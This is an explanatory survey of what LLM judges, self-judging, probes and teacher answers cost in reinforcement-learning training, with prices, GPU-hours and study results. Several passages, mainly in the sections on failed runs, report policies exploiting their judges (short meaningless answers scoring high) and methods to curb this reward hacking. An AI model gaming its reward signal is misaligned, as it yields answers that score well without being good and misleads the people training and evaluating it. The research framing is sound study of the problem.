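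A judge's size is a poor guide to its price. GPT-OSS-120B has about fifteen times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B but costs only 55% more per verdict, because it uses only about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token. It was also the most accurate candidate judge that Mahmoud and colleagues tested. Prices for small models also vary between companies. In early October 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, ten times Luna's rates.

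The cost of a verdict depends on its length as much as on the price per token. If GPT-6.2 Astra wrote 3,000 tokens of reasoning per verdict instead of 300, pointwise judging would cost $262 per step. The judges in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) generate only one token per criterion, and a program reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" from it. This method would cut Qwen3-8B's pointwise cost from $0.77 to $0.40. Some models don't allow such short verdicts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page for the previous large model, lists "low" as the lowest reasoning setting, so developers would need to budget for more than one token.

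### Discounts

Item-by-item rubrics repeat the same question and answer in every call, and providers charge less for text they have recently processed. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes, and usually a tenth of the normal price to read it again. If a question and answer total 5,000 tokens and there are seven criteria of 100 tokens each, the judge processes 35,700 input tokens at full price when nothing is stored. Storing the question and answer reduces the charge to the equivalent of 5,000 × 1.25 + 6 × 5,000 × 0.1 + 700 = 9,950 tokens, a saving of 72%. The criterion has to come last in the prompt so that the text before it is the same in every call.

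Providers also give discounts for slower answers. OpenAI takes 30% off eligible requests to GPT-6.2 Astra that can wait up to two hours, and 40% off those that can wait up to eight. These discounts suit DPO, because a large batch of pairs can be labeled between rounds. GRPO needs its rewards before each update, so a two-hour wait at each of 300 steps would add 25 days.

### Why self-judging is not free

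A self-judge makes as many calls as an external judge with the same format, and each call runs a model of the policy's size. In the example, using Qwen3-8B as its own judge costs 50% more than using GPT-6 Luna. With the seven-item rubric, self-judging accounts for 78% of the step's cost, close to the 70–80% of step time that Ye and colleagues measured. Repeated grading increases the cost further. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* graded every answer 11 times, which would take 22,528 calls in this example.

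Self-judging avoids the need for a second model. *AgentTune* (2026), a software framework for training models that use tools, lets a judge reuse a model that is already loaded. That works if the judge changes as the policy is trained. A frozen self-judge requires storing a copy of its original parameters, although DPO already keeps a frozen reference copy.

Self-judging can also be done with far fewer tokens. *LaSeR* (2025) reads a score from the probabilities the policy gives for one further token after its answer ends. In the example, this adds 2,048 tokens, compared with about 614,000 for written verdicts. The policy first has to learn to make those probabilities a meaningful score, and *LaSeR* uses a verifier's rewards to teach it.

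### What votes and certainty rewards cost

A majority vote over the eight samples costs almost nothing, because GRPO has already drawn them and a program only has to compare the final answers. A larger vote costs more because it needs extra samples. If developers drew 64 samples per prompt for the vote and trained on eight of them, Qwen3-8B would write 14,336 extra answers per step, at a cost of about $5.16. Using GPT-6 Luna to mark the seven-item rubric would cost less than that.

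Among the certainty rewards that He and colleagues compared, sequence probability requires only the probability of each written token, which GRPO already computes. Self-certainty and token entropy also require the probabilities of all the other tokens in the vocabulary. The policy computes these as it writes, but the software may not keep them. If a training program has to make an extra pass over the samples to get them, Thinking Machines bills that pass at the training rate. In the example, it would cost about $0.72, nearly as much as pointwise self-judging.

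### Hosting and waiting

A locally run judge occupies GPUs even when it is not grading. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, the judge takes one of the three GPUs in each training run. Liu and colleagues gave their reasoning judges as many machines as they gave the policy.

Training time alone can understate how much compute a judge adds. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that adding GPT-OSS-120B as a judge increased training time by 33%, from 8.8 to 11.7 hours. But the run with the judge also used five GPUs instead of four, so total compute rose by 66%, from 35.2 to 58.5 GPU-hours.

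A judge reached over the internet needs no local GPUs, but the policy's GPUs may sit idle until the verdicts arrive. *AgentTune* advises against calling such a judge for every answer during GRPO, on the grounds that the delay is large and the improvement in the signal is small. It recommends a compact classifier for training and keeps the full judge for testing. *AgentTune* can also store scores for reuse, but this helps only if the same answer comes up again, which is rare when the policy writes new answers at every step.

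### A small judge trained on bought labels

In August 2026, *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested whether developers could replace a large judge with a cheaper one. GPT-4o marked 3,766 criteria on 500 answers to science questions, which cost about $2.43. The researchers used these labels to train a probe on a frozen 1.7B Qwen3 model, and the probe supplied the rewards for training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO. In a matched run, the rewards came from an 8B Qwen3 model that generated a verdict on each criterion. GPT-4o graded both trained policies on 100 test questions.

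| Measure | 1.7B probe | 8B generative judge |
|---|---|---|
| Total judge time | 8,390 seconds | 89,912 seconds |
| Elapsed training time | 8 h 52 min | 11 h 12 min |
| Policy's score (0.232 before training) | 0.643 | 0.594 |
| 95% interval for the score | 0.573–0.708 | 0.523–0.662 |
| Gain per hour of judge time | 0.18 | 0.014 |
| Gain per hour of elapsed time | 0.046 | 0.032 |

Replacing the 8B judge with the probe cut judge time by 91% but elapsed time by only 21%. Judge time adds up calls that run in parallel, so the 8B judge accumulated 25 hours of judging in an 11-hour run. Writing the answers, updating the policy and saving checkpoints also take the same time with either judge. The probe is about 12 times as efficient by judge time and 1.4 times as efficient by elapsed time. The smaller figure matters for developers who rent all their GPUs for the length of the run.

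The quality results are less certain. Each judge was used in only one training run, and the intervals overlap widely. GPT-4o both supplied the probe's training labels and graded the policies, which gave the probe an advantage over a judge that had never learned from GPT-4o. In a blind comparison, a human annotator preferred the probe's policy to the untrained one on 72 of 100 questions, but no human compared it with the generative judge's policy. The evidence that the probe gives equal quality at a lower cost is stronger than the evidence that it gives higher quality.

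The two judges differ in both size and method. The 8B model has 4.7 times as many parameters as the other, so size could explain much of the 10.7-fold difference in judge time. A run with a 1.7B generative judge would have separated the two effects.

Using a larger probe did not help. Probes on 4B and 8B models agreed with GPT-4o slightly more often on fixed answers, but the policies trained with them scored only 0.588 and 0.506. In eight groups sampled late in training, the 8B probe gave every answer a reward above 0.95, which left GRPO very little to learn from.

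### Labels with a one-time cost

Developers pay the probe's $2.43 cost once and spread it over many runs. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which trains a policy to check claims by asking questions about them, reports both one-time and per-run compute. A run took 240 GPU-hours with a 32B judge. With a set of eight small models totalling 3.2 billion parameters, it took 48, plus 24 to train the small judges the first time. Five runs would take 1,200 GPU-hours with the large judge and 24 + 5 × 48 = 264 with the small ones. Switching to the small judges lowered accuracy from 86.3 to 85.8 on the main tests and by about a point on each of two others.

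In *Codifying the Judge* (2026), a language model writes 80 programs that grade answers in its place. Labelling 20,000 answer pairs this way cost about a fiftieth of what GPT-4 labels cost, and the programs can label more pairs without further fees. Reward models trained on the programs' labels scored about four points higher on RewardBench than those trained on GPT-4's. The study used the labels to train reward models, so it doesn't show how well the programs would hold up when a policy is trained directly against them and could learn to exploit their flaws.

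### One teacher answer per prompt

Another way to save is to buy one good answer per prompt instead of a verdict on every sample. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, published in January, designed such a method for organisations that run small models on their own machines. A stronger model, the teacher, answers each prompt once. The policy then writes several samples and scores each one with the teacher's answer as a reference. It also scores the teacher's answer against itself. Each sample gets a weight based on its margin:

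r_k = score of sample k − score of the teacher's answer

weight of sample k ∝ σ(γ × r_k) × e^(r_k/τ)

The constants γ and τ control how strongly the weights favour the best samples. Training moves the policy's probabilities for the samples towards these weights. "Positive-unlabeled" refers to the starting point, one answer assumed to be good and a group of unlabelled samples.

In the example step, the teacher writes 256 answers instead of 2,048 verdicts, but the policy makes 9 × 256 = 2,304 scoring calls. With GPT-6.2 Astra as the teacher and Qwen3-8B as the policy, the answers cost $6.55 and the scoring about $1.13. The total of $7.69 is 81% less than the cost of pointwise judging by Astra. Developers can also store the teacher's answers for later passes over the same prompts, because the answers don't depend on the policy.

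The saving comes with a weaker labeller, because the teacher never receives the policy's answers. Kou and colleagues say that their method beats using the teacher as a judge, but their results don't include a run with the teacher as a judge. Their theory does not make up for the missing comparison. They prove that the weighted average margin is at most τ log K below the best of K samples. With their τ of 1.2 and eight samples, that limit is 2.5, which is larger than any score in their examples, where the scores are at most 1. They report the number of teacher calls, but not dollar costs or GPU-hours.

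After learning to imitate the teacher, Qwen2.5-7B won 61.3% of comparisons with GPT-4o on geometry problems. Using equal numbers of teacher calls, further imitation on new prompts raised this to 67.8% and the full method raised it to 72.4%. The extra 4.6 points required only local computing. On a creative writing task, further imitation lowered the win rate from 53.8% to 35.2%, while the full method raised it to 58.8%.

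*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) also needs one reference answer per question. It calculates rewards from the policy's own probabilities and draws no extra samples, so most of the labelling cost comes from obtaining correct references.

### Calibration labels

External judges often need some trusted labels before training starts. Agnihotri and Kapoor used 1,024 labelled answers to calibrate theirs. Self-labels can need them too, because majority-vote training has to stop before it collapses. Shafayat and colleagues used 1% of DAPO problems, or about 174 gold answers, to find a stopping point.

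The cost of a label depends mostly on who supplies it. GPT-4o's 3,766 labels cost less than a tenth of a cent each. A person who spent half a minute on each would need about 31 hours. Lee, Phatale and colleagues estimated in 2023 that AI labels were more than ten times cheaper than human ones. Cheap labels also contain the labeller's mistakes. A human annotator who checked 600 GPT-4o labels on a related set of questions disagreed with 9.1% of them, weighted by importance.

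Developers may not need many labels. On a fixed set of science answers, the 1.7B probe scored 0.805 out of 1 after training on 100 questions and 0.834 after training on 1,000.

### The cost of failed runs

If a share f of runs fails and developers repeat each failure, the average cost of a usable run is

cost of one run / (1 − f)

The trained model exploited the judge in three of Zhou's five runs with Gemma-3-12B. At that rate, a usable run would cost on average 2.5 times as much as a single run. This estimate assumes that failures are random and that developers can recognise them, which requires gold labels or a good test grader. When collapse is nearly certain, as in long majority-vote runs, repeating the run is pointless, and the money is better spent on finding a stopping point.

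A training run can finish quickly because it is failing. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, a run took 2.7 hours when the policy learned to exploit the judge and 5.5 to 7 hours otherwise, because the meaningless answers were short. Their audits, which estimated each flaw's exposure before training, took about 12 hours on a small GPU, while the main experiment took about 175 hours on a much larger one. An audit therefore takes little compute compared with a series of failed runs, but it can prevent those runs only if it covers the flaw the policy will find.

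Training past the policy's peak is also wasteful. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with GPT-4o-mini, more than half of the judge's verdicts came after that point.

Measures to keep a policy from exploiting its judge also require computation. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), for example, penalises large gradients. With this penalty, a 0.5B policy did as well with a 1.5B judge as with a 4B judge and no penalty. On the same eight GPUs, the run with the smaller judge took 84 minutes and the run with the larger one took 88, so the penalty used up nearly all of the time saved by the smaller judge.

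### Quality for the money

The studies with the best cost data compare external judges with each other, so the value of a self-label has to be estimated from call counts and prices. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, the 72B judge beat majority voting by only 0.7 points and had to grade 60,000 answers in each pass over the 7,500 problems.

The judge's price determines whether such a small gain is worth paying for. With the token counts used above, 60,000 verdicts would cost about $15 from GPT-6 Luna, $35 from GPT-OSS-120B and $1,200 from GPT-6.2 Astra. The judge led by 2.4 points on the smallest policy, and that gain would easily justify the price of the two cheaper models if they judged as well as the 72B model did.

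Open-ended answers can rarely be labeled by a plain vote, so the choice is often between two judges. In *Grad2Reward*, replacing the 1.5B self-judge with a 30B judge added only 0.7 points on average. The larger judge uses about 3 billion parameters per token, so it needed roughly twice the computation per token, as well as memory for a second model. Mahmoud and colleagues' results favor the stronger judge, because the policy trained with the weaker one got worse, so a judge that needs less computation is worth using only while its labels remain reliable.
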